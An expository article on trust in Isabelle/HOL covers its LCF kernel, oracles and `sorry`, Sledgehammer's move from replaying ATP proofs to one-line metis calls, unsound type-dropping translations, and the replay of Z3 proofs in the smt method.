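# Sledgehammer proof reconstruction and trusted SMT solver results in Isabelle/HOL

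## What Isabelle's kernel guarantees and what an oracle is

Sledgehammer is a tool in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that sends a proof goal to external automatic provers. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of the definitions, statements and proofs people write in its formal language. When an external prover reports success, Sledgehammer looks for a way to prove the goal again inside Isabelle and offers the user a line of proof text that does so. Mathematicians and verification engineers have used it since the 2000s, and developers of language models now use it too. Two systems that write Isabelle proofs, Thor and Draft, Sketch, and Prove, use Sledgehammer for many of the smaller steps. A training run can also reward a model each time Isabelle accepts its output.

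Isabelle/HOL is the version of Isabelle for higher-order logic, a typed logic whose variables can stand for functions and sets as well as individuals. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) lists among its uses the Flyspeck project, which verified Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, and the seL4 project, which verified an operating system kernel. People who build on such results need to know that Isabelle does not accept false statements, and their confidence rests on a design from the 1970s.

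### The LCF approach

Robin Milner and his colleagues built Edinburgh LCF to reason about functional programs. In his early experiments, Milner kept running out of memory because the program stored its proofs. According to Paulson and colleagues, he solved this with an abstract type, a data type that other code can reach only through a fixed set of functions. He named the type `thm`, for theorem, and made the logic's inference rules the only functions that create a `thm`. The type checker of ML, the project's programming language, rejects any program that tries to create one another way. A chain of inference rules must therefore have produced any value of type `thm`, so the system can discard the chain and keep only the statement.

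The part of the program that holds this type and its functions is the kernel. Isabelle's kernel works with judgements of the form Γ ⊢ B, which mean that B follows from the hypotheses Γ in the current theory. Wenzel (2025), in *The Isabelle/Isar Implementation*, gives six primitive inferences: one cites an axiom, one assumes a proposition, and the other four introduce and eliminate implication and the universal quantifier. Equality has a few axioms of its own. The elimination rule for implication is the familiar modus ponens:

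from Γ₁ ⊢ A ⟹ B and Γ₂ ⊢ A, infer Γ₁ ∪ Γ₂ ⊢ B.

In the code, this rule is the ML function `Thm.implies_elim`, which takes two theorems and raises an error if the premise of the first does not match the statement of the second. Two calls to other kernel functions are enough for a complete proof of A ⟹ A. `Thm.assume` applied to A returns A ⊢ A, and `Thm.implies_intr` then moves the hypothesis into the statement and returns ⊢ A ⟹ A. Proofs of real lemmas consist of far more calls of the same kind.

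Programs that search for proofs sit outside the kernel, and any user may write a new one. In Edinburgh LCF, such a program, called a tactic, took a goal and returned a list of subgoals that it claimed were enough to prove it. It also returned a function that was supposed to turn theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. The claim does not have to be trusted, because even if a tactic declared every goal solved, its function would still have to return a `thm` with the right statement, and for a false goal no sequence of kernel calls yields one. A faulty procedure can fail, run forever or prove something other than the goal, but it cannot produce a false theorem, provided that the axioms are consistent and the kernel is correct. Paulson and colleagues admit that this design makes proof procedures harder to write.

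The proviso about the kernel extends to the rest of the trusted computing base, which is all the software that must be correct for an accepted theorem to be a theorem. Besides the kernel, it includes Poly/ML, the compiler and runtime system on which Isabelle runs, and the operating system below that. *Release Candidates for Isabelle2026* (Makarius, 2026), a page on Makarius Wenzel's blog, lists the changes ahead of a final release planned for 24 October 2026. The second candidate, of 27 September, brought minor improvements of "kernel integrity" and some performance tuning of the Metis prover. A mistake in the kernel change could let in a false theorem, whereas a mistake in Metis, which works outside the kernel, could at worst make some proofs that used to go through fail. The third candidate, of 5 October, came with a patch to Poly/ML that concerns garbage collection, the routine that reclaims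 unused memory, which every Isabelle theorem also relies on.

The kernel's guarantee also covers only what a theorem states, including its hypotheses, and some hypotheses are easy to overlook. Wenzel gives an example in which Isabelle accepts a theorem whose statement is `False`. The example uses a type class, a collection of types that share some assumed properties. This class, `empty`, assumes that any x and y of the type are different, even when they are the same element. No type can satisfy that, so `False` follows by ordinary steps within the class. The kernel accepts the derivation but adds a sort hypothesis to the theorem, which restricts the result to the case where some type belongs to the class. Since no type does, nobody can discharge the hypothesis, and the logic remains intact.

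### Proof methods and Isar

Users rarely call kernel functions themselves. They state a lemma and name a proof method, an Isabelle procedure that tries to prove a goal. The method `simp` rewrites with equations, `auto` combines rewriting with logical search, `linarith` handles linear inequalities, and `metis` runs a small first-order prover whose inferences all pass through the kernel. For longer arguments there is Isar, a structured proof language that Wenzel, in *Isabelle/Isar*, presents as a framework for human-readable proof documents. A short Isar proof about natural numbers looks like this:

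```
lemma chain:
  fixes a b c d :: nat
  assumes "a ≤ b" and "b ≤ c" and "c ≤ d"
  shows "a ≤ d"
proof -
  have "a ≤ c" using assms(1,2) by (metis le_trans)
  then show "a ≤ d" using assms(3) by linarith
qed
```

The `have` line states an intermediate claim, and the `by` at its end names the method for proving it. Here `metis` takes one library fact, `le_trans`, the transitivity of ≤ on natural numbers. A reader can follow the argument from a ≤ c to a ≤ d without knowing how either method works.

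Paulson and colleagues point out that "proof" has two meanings in this setting. It can mean the formal deduction from axioms, or it can mean a text like the one above, which is closer to a program that searches for such a deduction. Isabelle normally keeps the text and discards the deduction. When someone builds the theory again from its sources, the methods run again and must succeed again, so a proof text that took its author an afternoon to find is only useful if its methods finish in reasonable time. (Isabelle can also record the deductions themselves as explicit proof terms, but this is an option that the user has to switch on.)

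### ATPs and SMT solvers

Specialised programs search for proofs much harder than Isabelle's built-in methods. An automatic theorem prover (ATP), such as E or Vampire, searches without human help, typically in first-order logic, where "for all" and "there exists" range over individuals only. It adds the negation of the goal to the available facts and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. For the lemma above, an ATP would receive a ≤ b, b ≤ c, c ≤ d, the transitivity law and the negated goal, a ≰ d. In the simplest case, it treats ≤ as a bare symbol with no built-in properties, so it would find no proof without the transitivity law in its input. Applying the law twice gives a ≤ c and then a ≤ d, which contradicts the negated goal.

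An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as Z3, veriT or cvc5, has built-in procedures for particular theories, including linear arithmetic. It too starts from the negated goal, and it checks whether any choice of values can make all its input formulas true at once. Given a ≤ b, b ≤ c, c ≤ d and d < a, its arithmetic procedure adds the four inequalities to get 0 < 0, and the solver returns "unsat", for unsatisfiable, without needing a transitivity law. Quantified facts are harder for it because it has to choose particular instances to try, whereas ATPs work with general facts directly. The distinction is not sharp, since some ATPs now support arithmetic and SMT solvers have become better with quantifiers.

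These five programs all contain a lot of C or C++ code, and none passes its steps through Isabelle's kernel. They return their answers to Isabelle as text.

### Oracles and their tags

Isabelle has long been able to turn such an answer directly into a theorem through an oracle, a registered function that creates a theorem without kernel inferences. Isabelle's *Documentation of oracles and their syntax*, an early text, names arithmetic decision procedures, model checkers, fast tautology checkers and computer algebra systems as candidates. It leaves the user responsible for ensuring that the external program is as trustworthy as the application requires.

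To register an oracle, a developer calls the kernel function `Thm.add_oracle` with a name and an ML function that maps an input to a proposition. The kernel returns a second function, which takes the same input and returns the same proposition as a value of type `thm`. The Isar command `oracle` does this from a theory file. Isabelle checks only that the proposition is well formed. Wenzel describes an oracle as a function that produces axioms on the fly, and a single oracle can stand for infinitely many of them.

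The Isabelle distribution includes a small example of an oracle in `Iff_Oracle.thy`. The oracle takes a number n, checks that n is positive and even, and returns the statement P ⟷ P ⟷ … ⟷ P with n copies of P, which is always true for such n. If the check mistakenly allowed n = 1, the oracle would return P for an arbitrary proposition P. The kernel would not detect the error, and anything could then be derived.

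An oracle's output differs from an ordinary axiom in that the kernel records each use of an oracle in a theorem's derivation, with a unique tag. Theorems derived from that one inherit the dependency. The system keeps this record even though it discards the proof itself. The commit *added command 'thm_oracles'* (wenzelm, 2019) introduced a command that prints the tags behind any theorem. The command follows the full graph of dependencies, including those that run through type classes. For example, if someone declares a new type to be ordered and uses an oracle for the required proof, a later lemma that relies on this declaration also has the tag, even if its own proof uses no oracle directly.

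Isabelle users most often meet an oracle through the command `sorry`, which ends a proof without proving anything, so that an author can outline an argument first and fill in the details later. Isabelle allows it during interactive work or when the option `quick_and_dirty` is on. Isabelle's reference manual warns that facts from such fake proofs are "not the real thing". Internally, `sorry` calls an oracle named `skip_proof`, which accepts any goal.

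The lemma from above, in one-line form, shows the difference:

```
lemma chain_metis:
  "a ≤ b ⟹ b ≤ c ⟹ c ≤ d ⟹ a ≤ d" for a b c d :: nat
  by (metis le_trans)

lemma chain_sorry:
  "a ≤ b ⟹ b ≤ c ⟹ c ≤ d ⟹ a ≤ d" for a b c d :: nat
  sorry

lemma longer:
  "a ≤ b ⟹ b ≤ c ⟹ c ≤ d ⟹ d ≤ e ⟹ e ≤ f ⟹ a ≤ f"
  for a b c d e f :: nat
  by (metis chain_sorry)

thm_oracles chain_metis
thm_oracles chain_sorry
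thm_oracles longer
```

For `chain_metis`, the command prints the heading "oracles:" with nothing under it. For `chain_sorry`, it prints one entry under the heading, `skip_proof`. If Isabelle was recording enough detail when the oracle ran, the entry also shows the proposition that the oracle asserted. The two lemmas have the same statement, and later proofs can use either in the same way.

The third lemma contains no `sorry`. Its proof is a call to `metis`, and the kernel checked every step from `chain_sorry` to a ≤ f. Yet `thm_oracles` prints `skip_proof` here too, because those steps start from an unproved statement. The statement happens to be true, but `metis` would have used it in the same way if it were false, and a search for `sorry` in the proof text of `longer` would have found nothing.

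The tag can also occur when nobody wrote `sorry`. With `quick_and_dirty` on, Isabelle's packages for defining functions and datatypes appear to skip some of their internal proofs to save time. A lemma about an ordinary function, proved by `auto`, may then depend on `skip_proof` in a batch build but not in an interactive session.

A theory can declare any proposition as an axiom, and the kernel does not count this as using an oracle. If a file stated the chain lemma as an axiom, `thm_oracles` would print an empty list for it, as it does for `chain_metis`. An empty list therefore shows only that a theorem uses no oracles, and readers have to check its axioms separately.

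### Hints or authority

Isabelle can use an external prover as a source of hints. Suppose Vampire proves the chain lemma and its output lists transitivity as the only library fact used. Isabelle can discard the rest of the output and call `metis` with `le_trans`, as in the example. Or it can redo each step of the external proof with kernel inferences. If Vampire has a bug, or if the translation from higher-order logic into Vampire's input language lost something, the attempt in Isabelle fails and no theorem results. The trusted computing base therefore stays the same, but Isabelle does part of the work twice, and the second attempt may run out of time even when the external proof is correct.

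The alternative is to trust the prover by registering an oracle that returns the goal as a theorem whenever the prover reports success. This is faster and avoids the risk that proof reconstruction fails. But the trusted computing base then includes both the prover and the code that translates the goal for it. The translation matters as much as the prover because the prover can correctly prove a mistranslated goal, and the oracle would then assert the original goal without a proof of it.

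Sledgehammer normally uses its provers for hints. Isabelle's `smt` method sends a goal to an SMT solver and by default rebuilds the solver's proof, but the `smt_oracle` setting makes it accept the solver's answer without rebuilding the proof. A theorem proved this way has an oracle tag, which `thm_oracles` lists just as it lists `skip_proof`.

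## How Sledgehammer came to re-prove results with metis, 2004 to 2010

Lawrence Paulson's group at the University of Cambridge first planned to take the whole proof that an ATP prints and repeat it in Isabelle, inference by inference, rather than use ATPs only for hints. In *Experiments On Supporting Interactive Proof Using Resolution*, Meng and Paulson tested whether resolution ATPs could help with interactive proofs at all, and devised a way to express Isabelle's type classes in first-order logic. *Automation for Interactive Proof* (Meng, Quigley and Paulson, 2005) describes the prototype that followed. The ATP was to run in the background and draw on a large library of lemmas without the user having to choose them. Isabelle would not trust the result, and the user would receive proof text to paste into a theory file.

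### Copying the proofs of SPASS

Resolution provers work on clauses, which are disjunctions of literals. A literal is an atomic statement or its negation. The resolution rule infers A ∨ B from A ∨ L and B ∨ ¬L. The prover stops when it derives the empty clause, which is a contradiction.

The prototype read the output of SPASS, a resolution prover that the group chose largely because its proofs were easier to interpret than Vampire's. Claire Quigley wrote Isabelle versions of its main inference rules, and the generated proof text applied them to literals identified by position. For example, the line `by (rule cl9 [binary 0 cl3 0])` resolved the first literal of clause 9 with the first literal of clause 3. This worked only if Isabelle and SPASS had the literals in the same order. Because SPASS reordered them, the prototype had to derive a rearranged copy of a clause before using it.

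Other obstacles were harder to get around. SPASS simplified its input before it started and used many slightly different inference rules. When it rewrote a term with an equation, its output did not show which part of which literal had changed. In the project's final report, Paulson calls the resulting reconstruction fragile. Joe Hurd had already met the same problem when he linked the proof assistant HOL4 to another ATP, Gandalf. In *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer*, Paulson and Blanchette write "We should have known better" and add that considerable effort had yielded only a handful of reconstructed proofs. Even a complete emulation of SPASS would have helped little with E or Vampire, which had their own rules and output formats.

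Meng and colleagues had already mentioned an alternative in 2005. Isabelle could extract only the lemma names from the ATP's output and then use a simpler prover that worked by Isabelle inferences to find the proof afresh. They suggested Hurd's prover Metis.

### How metis works

Hurd wrote Metis in ML for use inside proof assistants. It is a resolution prover with extra rules for equations, a combination known as the superposition calculus. Metis repeatedly takes a clause from a waiting list, usually a small one, and combines it with the clauses it has already processed. It combines two clauses by unification, which finds values for their variables that make a literal in one match a negated literal in the other. It also uses equations to replace terms, normally larger ones with smaller ones, so that it does not rewrite back and forth forever.

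In *First-Order Proof Tactics in Higher-Order Logic Theorem Provers*, Hurd gave this search its own small LCF-style kernel, in which each clause records the rule and the earlier clauses that produced it. Once the search derives the empty clause, a program can follow these records back to the starting facts and discard the rest of the search.

The version that Paulson's group connected to Isabelle has five rules. Paulson and Susanto, in *Source-Level Proof Reconstruction for Interactive Theorem Proving*, list them as follows:

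- `axiom` introduces a clause that Isabelle already has as a theorem.
- `assume` produces L ∨ ¬L for any literal L.
- `instantiate` replaces variables by given terms.
- `resolve` removes L from one clause and ¬L from another and joins what remains.
- `equality` produces ¬(s = t) ∨ ¬L ∨ L′, where L′ is L with one occurrence of s replaced by t.

The step a ≤ c in the earlier lemma about natural numbers, which `metis` proved from a ≤ b, b ≤ c and `le_trans`, needs only three of these rules:

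```
1.  a ≤ b                           axiom
2.  b ≤ c                           axiom
3.  ¬ a ≤ c                         axiom (the negated goal)
4.  ¬ x ≤ y ∨ ¬ y ≤ z ∨ x ≤ z       axiom (le_trans)
5.  ¬ a ≤ b ∨ ¬ b ≤ c ∨ a ≤ c       instantiate 4: x := a, y := b, z := c
6.  ¬ b ≤ c ∨ a ≤ c                 resolve 5 and 1
7.  a ≤ c                           resolve 6 and 2
8.  (empty)                         resolve 7 and 3
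```

Isabelle constructs a theorem corresponding to the clause on each line. Lines 1 to 4 come from the assumptions, the negated goal and the library. At line 5 the kernel instantiates `le_trans`, and at lines 6 to 8 Isabelle resolves clauses through kernel inferences on implications. The last line becomes a theorem that `False` follows from a ≤ b, b ≤ c and ¬ a ≤ c. Isabelle then derives a ≤ c by classical contradiction, again through the kernel.

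Metis may try thousands of combinations before it finds these eight lines, but Isabelle repeats only the eight. Isabelle also does not have to search for the substitution in line 5, because Metis has already found it by unification and recorded it.

Paulson and Susanto nevertheless found the port difficult. The clauses Metis handled carried little type information, so Isabelle had to work out the types again before it could turn a clause into a theorem. This made `instantiate` the hardest of the five rules. After reconstruction worked for untyped first-order problems, the group needed another five months to make it reliable for problems with types, type classes and higher-order features.

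### Line by line or all at once

The port gave the group two ways to use an ATP's proof. Paulson and Susanto first used it to rebuild proofs line by line, translating each clause in the ATP's output into an Isabelle formula and justifying it by a call to `metis` with the clauses from which the ATP had derived it. Since `metis` runs a full search on each step, it does not matter if the ATP omits a detail or reorders literals. They called this source-level reconstruction because the result is Isar text that the user can read, edit and keep. A user could find a proof on a powerful workstation and later rerun it on an old laptop with no ATP installed.

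The group based this on E, which printed its proofs in TSTP, a newly proposed standard format. Part of each proof concerned only Isabelle's type system. For example, E's proof of 0 ≤ f(x) + (−lb(x)), assuming that lb(y) ≤ f(y) for all y, had 22 lines, and the first established that the type was an ordered Abelian group. Isabelle handles such matters implicitly, so the translator deleted these lines. It could also merge steps to shorten the text. E took 303 steps to prove |h(x)| ≤ |c| × |f(x)| from the assumptions that |h(x)| ≤ c × |f(x)| for all x and that c ≠ 0. The translator reduced them to 61, or to 16 when Paulson and Susanto set it to keep only every fourth line, while the original hand-written proof had six lines. One of the 16 steps proved 0 ≤ 1, which was already a theorem in Isabelle's library.

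The other way was to discard the ATP's proof and call `metis` once, with all the facts that the proof had used. Paulson and Blanchette show both versions for the claim that the tail of a list is no longer than the list, `length (tl xs) ≤ length xs`. The line-by-line version of Vampire's proof assumes the opposite and makes five `metis` calls, proving intermediate statements such as `tl [] ≠ []`, before it reaches `False`. The single call fits on one line and consists of `metis` and the names of the five library facts that those steps used, including `drop_tl` and `append_Nil2`.

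A single Metis call has to rediscover the whole proof, and Metis is weaker than E or Vampire. In an experiment with 285 first-order problems, Meng and Paulson used an ATP to reduce nearly all of them to the axioms needed for a proof. Metis still could not solve 8% of the reduced problems in 10 seconds, or 5% in 60 seconds. Paulson and Susanto gave this as a reason for their line-by-line method, since the problems Metis could not solve were likely to be the hardest. They also thought it wasteful to use an ATP only to select facts when it had delivered a complete proof.

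The single call nonetheless became the usual form. It worked in most cases and spared users long scripts in which every formula was in clause form. The ATP also had to report only the axioms it had used. Gandalf otherwise looked promising, but the developers could not include it because they could not identify the axioms in its output. According to Paulson and Blanchette, at least one ATP developer could hardly believe that anyone would use his system just to filter lemmas.

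### The pipeline in 2010

Sledgehammer first appeared in nightly builds of Isabelle in February 2007, and the developers announced it as part of Isabelle2007 that November. By 2010, a user could start it with one click.

Sledgehammer's first step was premise selection, the choice of library facts likely to help with the goal. At first, the developers gave the ATPs only the lemmas that Isabelle's own automatic methods used, in two collections of several hundred each. Even these were too many, and the ATPs solved only trivial problems until the group added a filter. Tobias Nipkow then suggested that the filter search the entire library, which held around 10,000 theorems. Paulson and Blanchette admit they thought this unrealistic, but the filter worked at that scale, and users no longer had to know which lemmas existed.

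The filter scored each theorem by the constants it shared with the goal, giving more weight to unusual ones. It then repeated the process, also counting constants shared with the theorems already chosen, though each round counted for less. In the list example, the final proof uses `append_Nil2` (`xs @ [] = xs`), but neither the append operator `@` nor the empty list occurs in the goal. The theorem `append_eq_conv_conj` can connect the goal to `append_Nil2` because it contains both `length` and `@`. The method was less successful when a goal contained only common constants, because hundreds of facts then looked equally relevant. It also did not learn from earlier proofs.

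The next step was to translate the goal and the selected facts, usually a few hundred, from polymorphic higher-order logic into first-order logic. Polymorphic facts have type variables, so a single theorem about lists covers lists of numbers and lists of sets. Early versions of Sledgehammer first converted everything to clauses inside Isabelle, but by 2010 the ATPs received full first-order formulas. The translation then had to remove higher-order features. A function in first-order logic always takes the same number of arguments, but `map` in Isabelle can occur with two, one or none. Where necessary, the translation treated `map` as a constant and wrote its application to `f` as `@(map, f)`, where `@` is a first-order symbol for function application. It replaced λ-expressions, which define functions without naming them, with combinations of five fixed functions called combinators. Proofs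 that depended on real higher-order reasoning seldom succeeded.

Sledgehammer then ran several ATPs in parallel. Paulson and Blanchette report that E, SPASS and Vampire together solved as many problems in five seconds as Vampire, the best of the three, solved alone in two minutes. By 2010 Sledgehammer also ran a fourth system, SInE, remotely. Blanchette, Böhme and Paulson later added SMT solvers to the same set-up (*Extending Sledgehammer with SMT Solvers*). The developers had expected users to continue working while the provers ran, but most preferred to wait and see if Sledgehammer would find a proof for them.

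An ATP's proof often included facts that it did not need. A minimisation tool called the same ATP repeatedly with fewer of the proof's facts until it could remove no more. This cut the number of facts by about a third. It also made a fifth of the failed `metis` calls succeed, since fewer facts mean fewer combinations for Metis to try.

In the last step, the user inserted the one-line `metis` call into the theory. Isabelle then ran only `metis` whenever it checked the file. With 120 seconds for the ATPs and 30 for Metis, this pipeline solved 52% of the goals in the Judgement Day benchmark.

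### What happens when the translation drops types

The translation also determined how much type information the ATP received. Every term in Isabelle has a type, and a first-order prover without types can mix terms that Isabelle keeps apart. This can make the translation unsound, meaning that the ATP can derive a contradiction from facts that are true in Isabelle.

Isabelle's type `unit` has a single element, written `()`. It is therefore a theorem that every `x` of type `unit` equals `()`. If the translation drops the type of `x`, the clause becomes X = unity, where X can stand for anything at all, including numbers. An ATP can then combine it with a harmless fact about natural numbers, that no successor is zero:

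```
1.  X = unity           the fact about unit, without its type
2.  0 = unity           from 1, with X := 0
3.  Suc 0 = unity       from 1, with X := Suc 0
4.  Suc 0 = 0           from 2 and 3
5.  ¬ Suc N = 0         library fact about natural numbers
6.  (empty)             from 4 and 5, with N := 0
```

The clause in line 1 makes all things equal, but line 5 states that two things are unequal. The ATP has reached this contradiction without using the negated goal, so it can "prove" any goal this way, even n < n. Meng and Paulson (2007), in *Translating Higher-Order Clauses to First-Order Clauses*, give a similar example with a two-element type, whose untyped translation states that the universe has only two elements. They report that unsound proofs typically do not use the goal and contain "crazy combinations" of functions of different types.

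Suppose Sledgehammer receives the proof above for the goal n < n. It extracts the two facts, called `unit_eq` and `Suc_not_Zero` in Isabelle, and tries `by (metis Suc_not_Zero unit_eq)`. If Metis also works without full types, it may find the same six lines. Isabelle then starts to replay them with its own theorems. In its version of line 1, the variable has type `unit`, but line 2 substitutes 0, a natural number, for it. The types do not match, so the step fails and Isabelle creates no theorem. If Metis works with full types, it cannot make this substitution, and its search ends without a proof.

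Leaving out types also lets a function be applied to itself, which causes trouble even without types that bound the number of elements. One can define a function R that takes any x and returns ¬(x x). Applying R to itself gives R R = ¬(R R), a form of Russell's paradox. Isabelle's types rule out x x, but the combinators can express R if the translation leaves out their types. Hurd still used untyped translations in HOL4 and relied on reconstruction to catch such errors. He found them in less than 1% of goals and ran Metis again with types when they occurred.

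Isabelle could not leave out all type information. Hurd's users supplied a short list of theorems by hand, whereas Sledgehammer sent hundreds of clauses, many with overloaded symbols. In Isabelle, ≤ can mean the order on numbers or the subset relation. Only the order on numbers is linear, meaning that x ≤ y or y ≤ x for any x and y. An ATP without type information could apply linearity to sets and conclude that one of any two sets contains the other.

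The sound alternative is to attach a type to every term. The translated fact becomes ti(X, unit) = ti(unity, unit), where `ti` pairs a term with its type, and zero becomes ti(0, nat). The ATP cannot match ti(X, unit) with ti(0, nat) because `unit` and `nat` are different constants, so the bad proof fails at line 2. But the type labels take up a lot of space. If a function takes n arguments of type τ and returns a τ, then τ appears (n² + 5n + 2)/2 times in its application, or 4 times for one argument, 8 for two and 13 for three.

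Meng and Paulson compared this full translation with two lighter ones on 153 problems from Isabelle. The partial translation records the type of each function where it is applied. The constant-typed translation records only how a polymorphic constant is used, for example le(nat) for ≤ on natural numbers. They also tried optimised versions of the full and constant-typed translations, which used the application symbol `@` only where necessary. The sizes in the table are for one problem of median size, and the last column counts unsound proofs over the whole test.

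| Translation | Size in words | Deepest nesting of terms | Unsound proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12,317 | 18 | 0 |
| Full, optimised | 5,886 | 13 | 0 |
| Partial | 9,188 | 11 | 1 |
| Constant-typed | 3,909 | 9 | 2 |
| Constant-typed, optimised | 3,909 | 6 | 0 |

The optimised constant-typed translation solved the most problems with each of E, SPASS and Vampire, and the unoptimised full translation solved the fewest. Sledgehammer adopted the constant-typed approach. This translation is unsound despite the zero in the last row, because it attaches no types to variables, so the fact about `unit` would still become X = unity. The test contained no proof that exploited this, partly because Meng and Paulson had removed theorems with variables of type `unit` from the input, along with certain facts about the two-element type `bool`.

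Josef Urban ran an experiment with a larger selection of facts, using his system MaLARea, which learned from successful proofs which facts to try next. According to Paulson and Blanchette, it easily proved the entire Sledgehammer test suite because it had found a contradiction in the translated library and used it for every problem. They conclude that Sledgehammer worked only because its filter usually selected too few facts to produce a contradiction.

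Developers later found ways to keep the translation sound with fewer labels. The problem with `unit` comes from a fact that limits the number of elements, so the translation can often omit labels for infinite types such as `nat` and use them only for types that may be finite. The Isabelle source file *HOL/Tools/ATP/atp_translate.ML*, by Immler, Makarius and Blanchette, is used by both Metis and Sledgehammer and distinguishes three levels of soundness, named `Unsound`, `Sound_Modulo_Infiniteness` and `Sound`.

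The choice between these levels affects how many goals Sledgehammer can prove, but not whether the resulting theorems are true, because the translation and the ATP both lie outside the trusted computing base. Paulson and Blanchette were even prepared to accept Gandalf, an ATP with a reputation for unsoundness, because they considered a small share of incorrect proofs tolerable. When an ATP returns an incorrect proof, the `metis` call fails, and sometimes a real proof is missed that the ATP might have found if it had not stopped at the contradiction.

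A one-line `metis` call also checks only whether the goal follows from the listed facts, not whether the ATP's proof is correct. If the ATP's reasoning is unsound but the facts it used are enough for a correct proof, `metis` can find that proof, and the resulting theorem is as trustworthy as any other.

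## Replaying Z3 proofs in the smt method, 2009 to 2013

`metis` cannot repeat an SMT solver's arithmetic, because Metis has no procedures for numbers and can only use the facts about them that it receives. In 2009, the change *added new method "smt"* gave Isabelle another way to use these solvers, a proof method that Sascha Böhme had written at the Technische Universität München. At first the method accepted a solver's answer as an oracle. A month later, *added proof reconstructon for Z3* enabled it to replay proofs from Z3, Microsoft Research's SMT solver. Böhme had returned to the step-by-step approach that Paulson's group had tried on SPASS proofs and abandoned.

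### From the goal to the solver

The following goal about integers is small enough to trace through the whole method:

```
lemma "x < y ⟹ 2 * x + 1 < 2 * y" for x y :: int
  by smt
```

It is true because an integer y greater than x is at least x + 1, so 2y is at least 2x + 2. It would be false for real numbers, for example with x = 0 and y = 1/4.

The method first negates the goal, so the solver has to refute x < y and ¬(2x + 1 < 2y) together. This goal needs no library facts, but users can list them after `smt`, as they do after `metis`, and the method passes them to the solver as further assumptions.

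Z3 works in many-sorted first-order logic, in which every variable and function has a fixed type, or sort, such as the integers. The logic has no type variables or λ-expressions. The example already fits this logic, but most Isabelle goals need some preparation. *Isabelle/HOL and SMT* (Böhme, 2009) divides this preparation into two stages.

In the first stage, Isabelle keeps the facts as theorems while it rewrites them, so the kernel checks each change. It turns natural numbers into integers. For example, P(2 + x) becomes P(nat(2 + int x)), where `int` converts a natural number to an integer and `nat` converts it back. Isabelle also names each λ-expression, replacing `map (λx. x + 1) [1, 2] = [2, 3]` with the formulas ∀x. f x = x + 1 and `map f [1, 2] = [2, 3]`.

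The second stage changes only the terms that Isabelle is about to send, which is faster than rewriting theorems. It removes polymorphism by copying each polymorphic fact for the types that the problem needs. If a goal contains both lists of integers and lists of sets, a general fact about lists yields a copy for each. New copies can require further copies, so the method sets an upper limit. The second stage also separates formulas from other terms, because Isabelle treats a formula as a term of type `bool` and allows it as a function argument, whereas first-order logic does not. As in the translation for ATPs, an extra symbol stands for function application where the number of arguments varies. Böhme's source file defines this symbol by `fun_app f = f`, so it does not change a term's meaning.

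This translation keeps every variable's type, so it rules out the faulty proof about the type `unit` that Sledgehammer's early translation for ATPs allowed.

Isabelle then writes the problem in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. In version 2 of the language, the example looks like this:

```
(declare-fun x () Int)
(declare-fun y () Int)
(assert (< x y))
(assert (not (< (+ (* 2 x) 1) (* 2 y))))
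(check-sat)
(get-proof)
```

The solver can return "sat", "unsat" or "unknown". Only "unsat" helps to prove the goal, although a "sat" answer may come with a counterexample for the user.

### From Z3's proof to a theorem

Along with "unsat", Z3 prints a derivation of `False` from the assertions. A simplified version for the example has five lines:

```
1.  x < y                               asserted
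2.  ¬ (2x + 1 < 2y)                     asserted
3.  ¬ (2x + 1 < 2y) ⟷ 2y ≤ 2x + 1      rewrite
4.  2y ≤ 2x + 1                         mp 2, 3
5.  False                               th-lemma 1, 4
```

Isabelle parses this text and translates the formulas back into higher-order logic. It then works through the proof, turning the premises of each line into theorems before the line itself.

The kernel assumes the formulas in lines 1 and 2, which gives theorems such as x < y ⊢ x < y. Line 3 is an instance of an existing Isabelle theorem, ¬(a < b) ⟷ b ≤ a. Line 4 applies modus ponens to lines 2 and 3. Line 5 records that lines 1 and 4 contradict each other by the laws of some theory, but Z3 gives no derivation, so Isabelle's own linear arithmetic procedure has to find the contradiction again. It strengthens x < y to x + 1 ≤ y, doubles both sides to get 2x + 2 ≤ 2y, and combines this with line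 4 to get 2x + 2 ≤ 2x + 1, which is false.

The last line is now the theorem

{x < y, ¬(2x + 1 < 2y)} ⊢ False.

Isabelle compares the hypotheses of the replayed proof with the assertions it sent to Z3. The first hypothesis, x < y, is the lemma's assumption, and the second is the negated goal. A proof by contradiction therefore gives x < y ⊢ 2x + 1 < 2y, and Isabelle can discharge x < y to obtain the lemma.

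If a bug had led Z3 to print 2y ≤ 2x − 1 on the right-hand side of line 3, the equivalence would be false for x = y. No procedure in Isabelle could prove it, so the replay would stop there. An error in the translation would also only make the proof fail. Böhme, Fox and colleagues point out in *Reconstruction of Z3's Bit-Vector Proofs in HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL* that translating a formula from higher-order logic to SMT-LIB and back must return exactly the original. If it returned a different formula, the kernel would prove a correct theorem with the wrong hypotheses, and Isabelle could not use it to finish the proof. Both Z3 and the translation therefore stay outside the trusted computing base.

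### How Isabelle replays each rule

Z3's proofs use a fairly small set of rules. Böhme and Weber (2010), in *Fast LCF-Style Proof Reconstruction for Z3*, count 34, of which 19 are core rules, mostly for propositional reasoning, 5 concern equality, 7 concern quantifiers and 3 concern theories such as arithmetic. Many of them are easy to replay, but a few pack a lot of reasoning into one line. Böhme, in *Proof Reconstruction for Z3 in Isabelle/HOL*, describes five techniques from the first version:

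| Technique in Isabelle | Z3 rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A basic kernel inference | `asserted`, `hyp` | assume P to get P ⊢ P |
| One stored theorem | modus ponens; symmetry and transitivity of equality | from s = t and t = u, infer s = u |
| Several stored theorems in sequence | conjunction elimination, unit resolution, congruence | from P ∧ Q ∧ R, infer Q |
| General proof tactics | instantiation of ∀, normal forms, moving quantifiers | remove the quantifier from ∀x. True |
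| A special procedure | Skolem functions, local definitions, `rewrite`, `th-lemma` | 3 + 0 = 3 |

A stored theorem has placeholders that Isabelle fills by matching. The theorem for modus ponens is ?P ⟹ (?P ⟶ ?Q) ⟹ ?Q, and filling in ?P and ?Q takes far less time than proving the instance from scratch. No single theorem can extract the parts of conjunctions of every length, so Isabelle applies ?P ∧ ?Q ⟹ ?P and ?P ∧ ?Q ⟹ ?Q repeatedly. Since Z3 often extracts several parts of the same conjunction, Isabelle splits it once and keeps all the parts.

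The kernel treats the rules `asserted` and `hyp` the same way, but `asserted` may introduce only formulas that Isabelle sent to the solver. With `hyp`, Z3 can temporarily assume any formula, as long as it later discharges the assumption with the rule `lemma`. If Z3 did not discharge it, the assumption would remain among the hypotheses of the last theorem, and the final comparison would detect it.

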